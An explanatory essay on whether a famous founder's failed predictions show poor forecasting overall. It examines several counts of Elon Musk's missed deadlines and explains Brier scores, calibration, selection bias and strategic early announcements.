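# Do a famous founder's failed predictions show poor forecasting overall?

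## What makes someone a good or poor forecaster

People use a forecaster's public track record to decide how far to trust the next prediction. Some founders of companies and movements are famous for their failed predictions. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has said for over a decade that self-driving cars would arrive the following year. Critics fault Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the web forum LessWrong and has warned for years that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, for some early predictions about technology and for later ones they find too vague to check. Many people conclude from such records that the founder is bad at forecasting.

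In Musk's case there is no shortage of misses. Greenberg and M., in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, found that about 16% of 43 dated predictions came true on time, and a New York Times count of 602 business goals, which NDTV's *Elon Musk set 602 business goals in 15 years* summarises, put the share at about 19%. But a critic who cites such figures could be drawing any of three conclusions, and they need very different amounts of evidence:

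- Discount the founder's next claim of the same kind. If the last several launch dates slipped, expect the next one to slip.
- The founder is overconfident in their own field, meaning surer of things there than the results justify.
- The founder forecasts poorly in general, including on subjects that have never come up in public.

Discounting a founder's next claim requires less evidence than any other conclusion drawn from failed predictions. In August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compared this with Musk's guess from April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and argued that reporters should have checked Musk's poor record on timelines before repeating the new date. This is a fair use of his record, but the state of the technology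 also matters, and a claim that someone keeps repeating with a later date can still come true eventually.

Some people have made money just by discounting Musk's claims. Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Haters Have Found a Hilariously Easy Way to Make Money*, describes how David Bensoussan made over $36,000 by betting against them on prediction markets (sites where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens). He bet $10,000 that Musk would not found a political party and earned a 10% return, so the market price already implied only about a 9% chance of a new party. Other traders had done most of the discounting, and Bensoussan profited from the rest without needing a view on how well Musk judges engineers or rocket designs.

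Some critics go further and accuse Musk of overconfidence. Jotto999 (2022), a pseudonymous user of the forecasting site Metaculus, called Musk "famously uncalibrated" in the discussion under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, citing bad timeline predictions in Musk's own domain. Greenberg and M. reach all three conclusions in one article. They advise readers not to change their minds much when Musk predicts something, then find Musk "extremely overconfident", and in their key takeaways call Musk an "unreliable forecaster" without limiting this to any subject, though most of the 43 predictions concern Musk's own companies. Each conclusion requires evidence that the previous one did not, and the standard measures of forecasting skill make it fairly clear what that evidence is.

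### How to score a prediction

A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen, ideally with a probability and a date. Resolving a forecast means deciding, under stated criteria, whether the event happened. The choice of criteria can affect the result. Tangermann describes a market on whether Tesla would launch a robotaxi service before July 2025. Musk called it a "money-making opportunity" and the odds roughly tripled, to about 40%. The rules counted only a service open to the general public, which Tesla did not have by the deadline, so people who had bet on a launch lost their money. Under a looser rule, the same events might have counted as a success.

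The hit rate is the share of resolved predictions that came true as stated, by the stated date. It is the easiest measure to compute, but crude. It counts a feature that arrives two years late as a miss, the same as one that never arrives.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. An overconfident forecaster is right less often than their stated confidence implies, for instance 70% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure.

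Good calibration is surprisingly cheap, though. Greenberg and M. point out that a person could answer every yes-or-no question by flipping a coin, claim 50% confidence each time, and be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing. What the coin-flipper lacks is discrimination, the power to tell likely events from unlikely ones. (The technical literature calls this "resolution", which has nothing to do with resolving a question.)

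A single number can reward both abilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one for the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had spent decades arguing over how to grade themselves. For yes-or-no events the modern version, as *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) writes it, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

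Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of events, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

A forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten events, of which seven happen, gets an average Brier score of 0.25. Each of the seven hits adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the three misses adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a total of 2.5 over ten forecasts. Someone who says 50% every time also scores 0.25, whatever happens, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² both equal 0.25. So on this measure, the forecaster who was right seven times out of ten did no better than someone who expressed no opinion.

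Overconfidence made the score worse. If the same forecaster had said 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21. Brier remarked that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". The gap is squared so that, on average, forecasters can't improve their scores by claiming more certainty than they have.

The score also splits into parts, which Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, explains in plain terms:

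Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty measures how hard the set of events was to predict, and the forecaster has no influence on it. It equals f × (1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened, so it is highest when half of them happen. In the example above, uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Discrimination is zero because the forecaster gave all ten events the same number and so did not distinguish between them. Combining the three terms gives 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25, the same score as before.

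In Brier's own example, a forecaster shows some discrimination by varying the probability of rain across ten occasions, on three of which it rained. The forecaster scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (lower is better). Brier's original scale runs to 2, so the modern equivalents are about 0.10 and 0.21. Always saying 30% would have been perfectly calibrated on those ten occasions, but it would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

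All of this is hard to apply to founders, who seldom attach probabilities to their predictions. In 2014 Musk said he was confident that in less than a year a Tesla would drive from highway on-ramp to exit without the driver touching the controls. He gave a deadline but no probability. Greenberg and M. argue that an unqualified public prediction implies more than 50% confidence, because otherwise it would mislead the audience. This seems right for ordinary speech, but it only sets a minimum. A founder whose unqualified predictions fail half the time was slightly overconfident if "will" meant 55% and very overconfident if it meant 95%.

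### Why a hit rate means little on its own

Greenberg and M. illustrate the problem of difficulty with archery. An archer who hits 16% of the time is terrible if the target is large and ten feet away, but could be incredible if shooting at distant drones from a galloping horse.

Numbers make the comparison sharper. Suppose that well-informed people give each of 100 events a 2% chance, and that 16 of the events happen. Someone who had singled out those 100 events as worth taking seriously was right only 16% of the time, and yet they happened eight times as often as everyone else expected. That person may be very skilled. Whether they are also calibrated depends on the probability they stated:

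| Probability given to each of the 100 events | Brier score if 16 happen |
|---|---|
| 2% (everyone else) | 0.154 |
| 16% | 0.134 |
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.682 |

Suppose a forecaster picks out events that everyone else dismisses, and 16% of them happen. The forecaster scores better than everyone else by giving each event a 16% chance, but far worse by giving each a 90% chance, even though the hit rate and the skill at noticing neglected possibilities are the same. A founder could easily be unusually good at spotting what others wrongly dismiss and much too sure of it. Calling that founder a poor forecaster would be accurate about their probabilities but would overlook this valuable skill.

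To judge whether a founder's predictions were unlikely to come true when made, one needs a reference class, a set of comparable cases whose outcomes show how hard such predictions are to meet. Other carmakers' launch dates could serve for a car, and other rocket programmes' schedules for a rocket. Forecasts that other people made about the same event at the time are even better, if they exist.

Brier scores also depend on how difficult the questions are. Lewis notes in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* (2023) that a score of 0.3 may be good or bad depending on the questions, and that anyone can push their score toward 0 by forecasting the obvious, such as putting 100% on "no" the day before a question closes. Good Judgment Open, the forecasting site Lewis used, therefore shows each user the median score of other people on the same questions. MacKay goes further in *Who has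 the best probabilities?* (2025), saying that there is no fair way to compare scores across different sets of events.

A founder speaking on a stage chooses the question, the wording and the date, and usually nobody else in the room makes a numerical forecast of the same event. Forecasting tournaments are designed to avoid this. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* describes tournaments in which participants forecast the same events, under criteria the organisers set in advance, over periods from a few weeks to several months.

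Even on identical questions, the better forecaster of unlikely events will look worse most of the time. Lewis describes a market at 2% and a forecaster who says 8%. If the forecaster is right, the event fails to happen in 92 cases out of 100, and in those cases the market scores slightly better, by 0.006. In the other 8, the forecaster scores better by 0.114. Averaged over all 100, the forecaster comes out ahead by less than 0.004 per question. In a short record of such forecasts, the forecaster would probably lose to the market on every question.

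It takes many questions to distinguish skill from this kind of luck. MacKay compares an imaginary forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with a rival who is always off by ten percentage points. On events that are close to coin flips, the rival still has a 16% chance of coming out ahead after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400. Larger errors can be detected with fewer questions, but ten may still be too few. In the earlier example, seven out of ten events happened at a stated 90%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time, though chance could not plausibly explain 70 out of 100.

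These figures assume that the events are independent, but a founder's predictions often are not. Five missed dates for the same self-driving software may all come from one mistaken belief about how hard the software is to write. That is still a serious error, but weaker evidence of poor judgment than five unrelated errors would be.

### The full record and the public record

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* lists what a meaningful track record requires: forecasts registered in advance, wording clear enough for people to agree on what happened, explicit probabilities, and enough forecasts to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking. Jotto999 wrote the list against people who claim a good record without having one, but it applies equally to claims that someone else's record is bad. A collection of famous failures usually lacks explicit probabilities and doesn't rule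 out cherry-picking.

The full record is all the predictions a person made in a period, including small and private ones. A founder makes these constantly, about whether a supplier will deliver on time, whether a candidate will accept the job, or whether a prototype will survive its next test. The public record is the part the person said publicly and others can still find. Very few people write down the rest. Greenberg is an exception, having logged 149 personal predictions on Fatebook, a tracking tool. Greenberg's average confidence was 71%, and 67% of the predictions came true, which is close to calibrated overall. An outsider searching the web would probably have found few of these predictions.

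A hit rate from the public record describes a founder's full record only if the public predictions resemble the rest, and there are good reasons to expect that they don't. Bold predictions are more likely than dull ones to be made on stage or reported in headlines. Whether a prediction came true can also affect whether it is reported or remembered. Greenberg and M. concede that journalists may report Musk's wrong predictions and ignore the right ones, which would push the public hit rate below the true one. Lewis observes that people tend to remember and report their own successes, which would push it above. Collecting more quotations selected in the same way would make the estimate of the public hit rate more precise but would not correct these biases.

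A founder's record of bold public predictions is a reasonable guide to whether to discount the next big announcement, since that announcement will be bold too. But if people have overlooked the predictions that came true, they will discount it too much. Judging the founder's forecasting in general would depend mostly on predictions that nobody outside the company has heard.

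## What counts of Elon Musk's predictions have found

Several groups have counted how many of Musk's public predictions came true on time, and their figures range from about one in six to about one in three. Much of the difference comes from which statements each group collected and how it treated those that nobody could check.

### The New York Times count

The largest count appeared in June 2026, as SpaceX prepared to go public. *Elon Musk Has Delivered on Few of His Hundreds of Public Business Goals*, by Grind, Ewing and colleagues, compared what Musk had said about his companies with what they later did. The reporters went through more than 69,000 of Musk's social media posts from 2011 to January 2026, plus 19 Tesla investor calls since 2021. They kept only statements in which Musk publicly committed to a future deadline, and they left out podcasts and press interviews. That produced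 602 goals for Tesla, SpaceX, X, xAI, Neuralink (brain implants) and the Boring Company (tunnels). 陈 (2026), in *马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一*, gives the fullest account of these sampling rules.

Reading every post turns up dull goals that no journalist reported and that a search for famous predictions would miss. But without interviews, the count omits some of Musk's boldest claims.

Musk met 19% of the 602 goals on time, and another 35% came late or never. The reporters could not verify 33%, NDTV explains, either because there was no public update or because the goal was too vague to measure. The deadlines for the remaining 13% had not arrived. (陈 puts the on-time share at 30%, but NDTV's 19% agrees with The Daily Beast, which reports fewer than one in five. The 30% may be a slip, or may come from a looser standard.)

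The 19% is too low to use as a hit rate, since it divides by all 602 goals, including those that Musk still had time to meet. Taking out the 13% that were not yet due leaves about 524 goals. Musk met about 114 of these on time and missed about 211, and nobody knows what happened to the other 199 or so. The hit rate therefore depends heavily on what one assumes about them:

| Assumption about the unverifiable goals | On-time share of goals already due |
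|---|---|
| All of them failed | 22% |
| They succeeded as often as the verified ones | 35% |
| Three-quarters of them succeeded | 50% |
| All of them succeeded | 60% |

Both extremes are unlikely. A company that meets a goal usually has reason to announce it, so goals with no announcement probably failed more often than they succeeded, which would put the true share below 35%. But a small software change that Musk promised in a reply to a customer could easily have arrived without an announcement. Where a goal was too vague to measure, there may be no right answer about whether it was met.

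The yearly figures suggest that Musk's success rate fell. He announced 13 goals in 2015 and achieved nearly three-quarters of them, while in 2020 he announced 27 and met fewer than half on schedule. But these two years account for only 40 of the 602 goals, and a difference such as 9 of 13 versus 13 of 27 could easily be chance. The two figures also may not use the same standard, because the published summaries describe the 2015 goals as achieved and the 2020 goals as achieved on schedule.

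Musk's more recent years are probably more informative. According to FlowingData, a data visualisation site, he has announced more goals over time, but the number he achieved each year changed little in the past five years. A success rate can fall this way without the companies getting worse at delivering. But for someone deciding how far to discount Musk's next date, the reason matters less than the recent rate, which is lower than the rate for the whole period.

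About 150 of the goals concerned SpaceX. The company reached 32% of these within a year of the target date, and 19% more than a year late or never. The rest were unverifiable or not yet due. Among SpaceX goals with a known outcome, about 63% were therefore reached no more than a year late. This can't be compared directly with the 35% for all verified goals, because only the SpaceX figure counts goals reached up to a year late. The two figures therefore don't show whether Musk predicts rockets better than cars.

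### The Clearer Thinking count

Greenberg and M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, searched Musk's posts for words such as "predict", "forecast" and "will". They also searched Google for interviews and for news stories about his predictions, and asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web, to find as many predictions as it could without favouring hits or misses. Then they checked each result by hand.

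Greenberg and M. counted a prediction only if it had an explicit or implied deadline that had passed. In 2012, for example, Musk said that China's real estate crisis would "explode" and that "They can't hide it for much longer". Greenberg and M. took this to mean that the crisis would come soon. That is a natural reading, but a grader still has to decide how many years "soon" allows.

They dropped predictions without a deadline, on the grounds that these can never be false, only true or not true yet. This removed a few of Musk's successes, including a prediction that all media would merge into the internet. They also left out predictions that almost anyone would make and ones Musk could very easily fulfill himself, such as Tesla making a public announcement on a Thursday. Excluding these makes sense in a test of foresight, but it lowers the hit rate because most of them would have come true.

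Of the 43 remaining predictions, 7 (16%) came true on time. Even if these were a random sample of independent predictions, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The rate among the Times's verified goals was 35%, which is outside that range. The two counts probably differ because they sampled different kinds of statement, as a search for news stories about Musk's predictions mostly finds those that attracted coverage.

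Greenberg and M. published a preliminary version and asked readers to suggest predictions it left out. Thousands of people saw it, and their suggestions led to a few changes but no meaningful difference in the result. This is somewhat reassuring, although readers are also more likely to suggest predictions they remember.

The number of predictions on each subject is small. Musk was right on 2 of 17 predictions about Tesla or cars, 2 of 10 about SpaceX, 1 of 2 about Neuralink, and none of 4 about the Boring Company and X, for a total of 5 of 33 about his companies. He was right on 2 of the 10 other predictions, which covered society, AI, COVID and miscellaneous topics. Only those ten are evidence of how well Musk forecasts outside his own businesses, and one more correct prediction would have raised his success rate on them from 20% to 30%.

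### Musk's claim to aim for the 50th percentile

Musk seldom gives a probability for an individual prediction, but in 2024 he posted that he generally aims for the 50th-percentile date when predicting timing, so that half of these predictions will be late and half early. For a 50th-percentile date, the speaker thinks the event is equally likely to happen before or after it.

This is a more forgiving standard than the confidence of over 50% that an unqualified prediction implies, but the results still fall well short of it. If each of the 43 predictions had an even chance, 21 or 22 should have come true on time. If they were also independent, the chance of 7 or fewer successes would be:

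P(7 or fewer) = [C(43, 0) + C(43, 1) + … + C(43, 7)] / 2⁴³ ≈ 0.0000045

Here C(43, k) is the number of ways to pick k successes out of 43. The answer is a little over 4 in a million.

The figure of 4 in a million greatly overstates the evidence, because the predictions are not independent. Seventeen of the 43 are about Tesla or cars, and several of those may have failed for the same reason. Suppose the 43 carried only as much information as ten independent predictions, of which one or two succeeded. A forecaster who really gave dates he had a 50% chance of meeting would do that badly or worse between 1% and 5% of the time. This is still fairly strong evidence against Musk's description of his dates, but it would be weaker if the search missed many successes.

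Musk described this practice in 2024, but some of the predictions date from 2012 and 2014, when he may have chosen dates differently.

The goals in the Times count are not independent either, since more than 60 concern self-driving and robotaxis and 19 concern Mars. The count alone also cannot quite rule out Musk's claim, because the unverifiable goals could bring the share met on time to 50%. But that would require about three-quarters of the unverifiable goals already due to have been met on time, more than twice the rate among those the reporters could check. It is more likely that his dates are usually earlier than the 50th percentile, whether because he is overconfident or because he states them as targets.

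Musk also makes a broader claim about his foresight in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, where he complains that people don't realise that what he says "will come to pass". This version has no deadline, so predictions that come true late don't count against it, though they do count against the 2024 version.

### Self-driving claims and plainer ones

A list from Hudson Labs (2026), an investment-research company, makes it possible to check whether Musk's record looks much better without self-driving, the most notorious subject of his predictions. The list contains 151 predictions that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026, each graded on whether it came true by its deadline. It draws on interviews and presentations as well as posts and investor calls, so it includes claims of a kind that the Times left out, such as Musk's claim on a podcast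 in February 2019 that Tesla drivers would be able to sleep through a whole trip by the end of 2020.

The 47 earliest entries run from February 2019 to January 2022. Hudson Labs grades 8 of them as true on time and 36 as not. One is unresolved, because Tesla did not publish the production figure needed to check it, and two have deadlines around 2030. Sorting the 44 graded entries by subject gives the following:

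| Subject | Graded | True on time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving and robotaxis | 11 | 1 |
| Factory sites and openings | 5 | 3 |
| Date of Tesla's battery event | 3 | 0 |
| Vehicle deliveries and production totals | 6 | 1 |
| Launches of products and services | 8 | 2 |
| Profits, prices, energy products and other | 11 | 1 |

Musk's one successful prediction about self-driving was modest. On October 12, 2020, he said Tesla would release a limited beta version of its software on October 20, and it did. His other ten predictions were about cars that would drive themselves, and all failed.

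On this evidence, the self-driving and robotaxi claims do not account for Musk's low hit rate. His record on them is 1 out of 11, but without them it is still poor, at 7 out of 33, or 21%. The difference between the two rates could also be luck. If the eight successes had fallen at random among the 44 entries, one or none would have been a self-driving or robotaxi claim about a third of the time.

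Some of the clearer successes were also easy to arrange. Two of the three factory successes were promises to announce a site by a certain time, one in Europe and one in the US. Tesla could largely decide when to do that, and Greenberg and M. might well have excluded both. The third was a feat of construction. Musk had said in July that the Shanghai factory would be producing in volume by the end of 2019, and before the year ended it was making more than 3,000 cars a week.

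Yet control over the outcome did not always make Musk's predictions accurate. He first expected the battery event, a presentation for investors, in late 2019 or early 2020. He then said February or March 2020, and in January 2020 changed that to April. Tesla held it on September 22. The pandemic probably explains part of the delay, but Musk had already given a later date before it began.

### What yes-or-no grading hides

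In January 2020, Musk said that Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries that year. It delivered 499,550 cars. Hudson Labs grades this as a failure, correctly under its rules, but notes that the miss was only about 0.09%. It gives the same grade to Musk's April 2019 prediction that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year, and its first paid robotaxi service began in June 2025 with about ten cars, each with a safety monitor in the front seat. Although both predictions received the same grade, only the delivery forecast was accurate enough to plan around.

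Musk's other delivery forecasts were closer than their grades suggest, too:

| Year | Musk's forecast | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 400,000 deliveries | 367,500, or 8% short | No |
| 2020 | More than 500,000 deliveries | 499,550, or 0.1% short | No |
| 2021 | Growth of more than 50% | Growth of 87% | Yes |
| 2022 | Growth of more than 50% | Growth of 40%, or about 7% too few cars | No |

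One of Musk's four forecasts of Tesla's annual deliveries came true, and in the other three Tesla fell short by no more than about 8%. The successful forecast was the least precise of the four, since Tesla grew far faster than the threshold Musk had named. These results don't prove unusual skill, because forecasting a year's deliveries for a company one runs is easier than forecasting when a new technology will work. They do show that Musk's numbers about Tesla were sometimes quite informative.

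Counting repeated or corrected statements separately can also exaggerate failure. Musk first posted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars in 2019. Hours later, he corrected this, explaining that he meant an annualised rate of 500,000 by the end of the year, with deliveries of about 400,000. Hudson Labs lists the original post and both parts of the correction separately, and all three count as failures.

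The main thing a yes-or-no grade leaves out is how late something was. Of the 26 failed predictions outside self-driving and robotaxis, 10 came true within seven months after the deadline. The refreshed Model S, due in May 2021, reached customers on June 10. Tesla's insurance product came about three months late, and its Berlin factory delivered its first cars in March 2022 instead of 2021. With seven months' grace, the self-driving and robotaxi claims would stay at 1 success out of 11, while the other claims would go from 7 out of 33 to 17.

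So there is a real difference between the two groups after all, although the on-time rates barely reveal it. Musk's dates for ordinary products and events were often wrong by a few months. His dates for self-driving were wrong by years. (The ten late arrivals are not ten separate pieces of evidence. They come from only five delays, because Musk gave more than one date for most of them.)

Some trackers try to fix the problem with partial credit. MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, a satirical site, reports 8 predictions that succeeded on time, 14 that came true late, 5 that partly came true and 46 that failed. It gives half credit for late success and reports an accuracy of 24%. Counting only on-time successes would give 11%, and counting late ones in full would give 30%. These figures differ only because of the scoring rule. Half credit is only a slight improvement, because it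 treats a prediction that came true ten days late the same as one that came true ten years late.

A better method is to measure the delay itself, as New Space Economy (2026), a blog about the space industry, did for milestones at SpaceX and xAI. Its "slip ratio" is the actual wait from the announcement to the event, divided by the wait first announced. In 2011, SpaceX announced that its Falcon Heavy rocket would first launch in 2013. The rocket launched in February 2018, so the wait was 3.1 times as long as promised. The ratio can mislead when the original wait was short, so the blog also records the delay in months. For example, xAI's Grok 3 model has a ratio of 2.2 but arrived only about two months late.

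Nine of the completed milestones had an announced target date, and all nine came late, by between 2 and 55 months. Graded only on whether they met their dates, the predictions would score zero out of nine, even though the milestones include the first reflight of a rocket booster and the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Dragon capsule. The eight milestones involving flight hardware took a median of 2.75 times as long as announced. Readers can use that ratio, unlike the hit rate, to estimate a more realistic date. If SpaceX promises a new rocket in two years, a reader could expect it in five or six.

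Eight milestones is a small sample, however, and the ratio covers only those that SpaceX completed. New Space Economy also lists five targets for reaching Mars, all Musk's personal predictions, that SpaceX abandoned, replaced or had not met. For the hardware that flew, the median ratio was 2.74 for Musk's own dates and 2.80 for official guidance. This hints that the delays came more from the difficulty of building rockets than from Musk's personal optimism. But each median is based on only four cases, and some of the official dates came from the company Musk runs.

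A single grade can also hide uncertainty that Musk expressed. In 2011 he said that SpaceX would reach Mars in about ten years, or 15 to 20 in the worst case. The ten-year date passed in 2021 without a landing, but the outer limit runs to 2031, so the prediction could be counted as failed or as still open. Hudson Labs likewise grades things that Musk said Tesla "would" do, "could" do, "hoped" to do and "aimed" to do in the same way. For instance, it marks the aim of installing 1,000 solar roofs a week by the end of 2020 as a failure. The best quarter on record averaged only about 32 a week, but it is harder to tell whether Musk ever expected to reach 1,000.

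## How public deadlines can differ from private forecasts

These counts include only what Musk chose to say in public, and founders seldom announce their routine expectations. When a founder does announce a date, it may be a target that the founder privately expects to miss. A public record of missed dates could therefore reflect either poor forecasting or a habit of announcing dates earlier than the founder privately expects.

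### Why founders announce early dates

Investors are the most obvious audience. An opinion column in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) argued that the value of Musk's companies consists mainly of estimates about the future, including the $1.8 trillion he hoped SpaceX would be worth when it went public. Such estimates depend on timing. An investor who discounts future money at 10% a year would pay about $9.1 billion today for something worth $10 billion in one year, but only $8.3 billion if it took two years. At that rate, making the expected date one year earlier adds about 10% to the price, provided investors believe it.

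An early date also helps attract recruits and customers. An engineer choosing between two jobs may prefer the company that expects to launch next year, and a customer who expects a better car soon may not buy a rival's. The Next Web, in a 2022 list of Musk's failed predictions, suggested that his enthusiasm for Tesla's humanoid robot could motivate investors, staff and customers.

Founders also use deadlines to make staff work faster, and this motive is different because the announcement can change the outcome. Suppose a team would take 28 months if left alone, but takes 24 when the founder publicly promises 12. The promise was a bad forecast, but it saved four months. Such deadlines can also do harm. The Next Web, citing Fortune, quotes a former Neuralink employee who described "top-down dissatisfaction with the pace of progress" while staff thought they were moving at unprecedented speed.

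Some incentives favour late dates. A company that must pay its customers a penalty for late delivery has reason to promise a later date, and so does a manager who wants to beat expectations. But these cautious dates are less newsworthy, so they are probably less common in a founder's public record than in the full record.

The last motive is attention, which economists have studied in some detail, though among professional forecasters and not founders.

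### How publicity rewards bold forecasts

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters whose pay depends on both accuracy and publicity. Their pay falls in proportion to the square of their error, but those who predict the exact result share a bonus, so a correct forecast earns more when few others made it.

Suppose 100 forecasters all agree that the economy has a 40% chance of growing by 2% and a 5% chance of growing by 4%. If they care only about accuracy, they will all predict the average of the possible outcomes. Now suppose they care only about a publicity bonus, which is split among those who predict correctly. If they all predict 2%, each can expect 0.4% of the bonus (a 40% chance of a hundredth share), while anyone who switches to 4% has a 5% chance of getting all of it. Forecasters keep switching until 40 predict 2%, 5 predict 4%,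 and the other 55 predict other growth rates, at which point nobody gains by switching. The five publicly predict 4% growth even though they privately think it has only a 5% chance of happening.

To test this idea, Laster and colleagues examined 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 firms made between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasters, whose business depends on name recognition, to care most about publicity, and industrial corporations, which use forecasts for planning, to care least. The independents' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for the corporations. Independents also had the largest errors. The consensus, which anyone could have copied, was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records.

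The evidence is indirect, as Laster and colleagues acknowledge. Independent forecasters may simply be more overconfident or hold more unusual views. Firm type explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed from the consensus.

The model also doesn't fit founders very well. Its forecasters spread out on both sides of the consensus, whereas Musk's missed dates were nearly all too early. Laster and colleagues mention a better fit, which they call the "Rolodex hypothesis": journalists keep the numbers of people with extreme views and call them whether or not they turn out to be right. Someone who gains attention this way has a reason to be extreme in the same direction every time.

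A wish to look competent can make a public forecast more timid than the private one. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares a contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins with a market that judges each forecaster's talent from the forecast and the result. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, a forecaster's private information points to 4%, and the two sources are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 3%. In a large contest, the forecaster does best to say about 3.2%, because fewer rivals will share the prize if growth turns out high. If the forecaster instead wants to look well informed, and the market takes forecasts at face value, the best forecast to give is 2.5%.

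That result holds only if forecasters don't know how talented they are. Those who are sure of their talent, as many founders probably are, have a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed people tend to have more unusual views. But Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic model leaves out forecasters' ability to affect the outcome and their interest in what investors do with the forecast, both of which matter a great deal for founders.

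### A founder who announces half the expected wait

A simple model shows how much an early target can damage a founder's record. Suppose half of a founder's projects take less than 24 months, about 16% take less than 12, and about 16% take more than 48. (These figures hold if the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve and one standard deviation is a factor of two.) The founder knows these odds and privately expects each project to take 24 months, but always announces 12.

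Only 16% of the projects will meet the announced date. Had the founder announced 24 months, 50% would have, without any change in what the founder knew. The lower figure happens to be the hit rate that Greenberg and M. found for Musk. This doesn't show that Musk halves his dates, because a founder who sincerely expected 12 months would have the same public record:

| | Strategic founder | Overconfident founder |
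|---|---|---|
| Announced wait | 12 months | 12 months |
| Privately expected wait | 24 months | 12 months |
| Private probability of finishing within 12 months | 16% | 50% |
| Projects that finish within 12 months | 16% | 16% |
| Brier score of the private probability | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The strategic founder's private forecasts are perfectly calibrated, while the overconfident founder's score no better than assigning a 50% probability to every outcome. No one could distinguish the two founders using only their announcements and results.

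The difference hardly matters to a listener who only wants to know when the product will arrive. Both founders' projects typically take twice as long as announced, so anyone who has followed either founder for a while can double the time they announce next. Ottaviani and Sørensen make the same point about their contest, where listeners who know how forecasters exaggerate can work out the honest forecast.

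Correcting for a founder's usual delay works well only if the delay is fairly steady. If five projects, each promised in 12 months, took 22, 23, 24, 25 and 26 months, doubling the next promised time would give a useful estimate. If they took 13, 16, 24, 50 and 110 months, the median would still be 24, but doubling would be nearly useless for planning because the delays vary so much.

Musk's record contains both kinds of delay. For SpaceX hardware that eventually flew, multiplying the announced wait by about 2.75 gives a rough but usable date. The same method would have failed badly for self-driving. The Next Web dates Musk's first "next year" prediction to 2014 and counts the one in January 2022 as the ninth in nine years. A listener who tripled the wait in the first prediction would have expected self-driving Teslas by about 2017.

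Readers also cannot correct a public deadline to recover the private forecast if a founder gives the same date whatever they expect. A founder who says "next year" whether they expect 18 months or ten years reveals almost nothing about which they expect. Something similar happens in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model once the market realises that forecasters are managing their reputations. Forecasters then give only vague forecasts, such as "high" or "low", and nobody can recover the details.

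Judging whether a founder was strategic or overconfident requires evidence of what they expected at the time. The best evidence would be private forecasts with dates and probabilities. Internal schedules and budgets would also help, because a founder who really expects to run robotaxis in 12 months has to rent depots, hire support staff and buy insurance now, while one who privately expects 24 months can wait. Dates the founder gave where an error was expensive, such as in a contract with late fees, would help too. If these private dates were consistently later than the public ones, and about right, the public optimism was deliberate. If they were just as early, the founder was wrong in private too.

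Schedules written by employees are weaker evidence of the founder's private forecasts, because the founder may have read them and disagreed. Most of the evidence that has come out about Tesla is of this kind.

### What Tesla told a regulator, and what judges decided

In January 2021, Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. On a March 9 call, officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software at Tesla, to address Musk's statements about "L5 capability by the end of the year" from an engineering perspective. L5, or Level 5, means a car can drive itself anywhere without human help. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, quoted the DMV's notes from the call.

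Miguel Acosta, who led the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, wrote in his notes, "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." The notes became public through PlainSite, a legal transparency group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021). Acosta added that Tesla was at Level 2, meaning that a human driver must supervise the system (Insurance Journal, 2021).

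This is good evidence that Tesla's public and internal views differed, because a senior engineer who worked on the software did not support Musk's account of it. But the source is a regulator's summary of a phone call, and a company has reason to sound cautious with a regulator. The notes also don't show what Musk believed. He may have known that Level 5 was years away, or thought that his engineers were too pessimistic.

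An earlier case shows the same gap. In 2017, Musk and Tesla set a goal of making 5,000 Model 3 cars a week, missed it, and were sued by investors. Factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable, so he at least knew of their doubts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the suit's dismissal in January 2021. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, the court held that disagreement inside a company isn't enough alone to show intent to deceive. It also held that such goals are forward-looking statements, which US law protects if the company attaches meaningful warnings.

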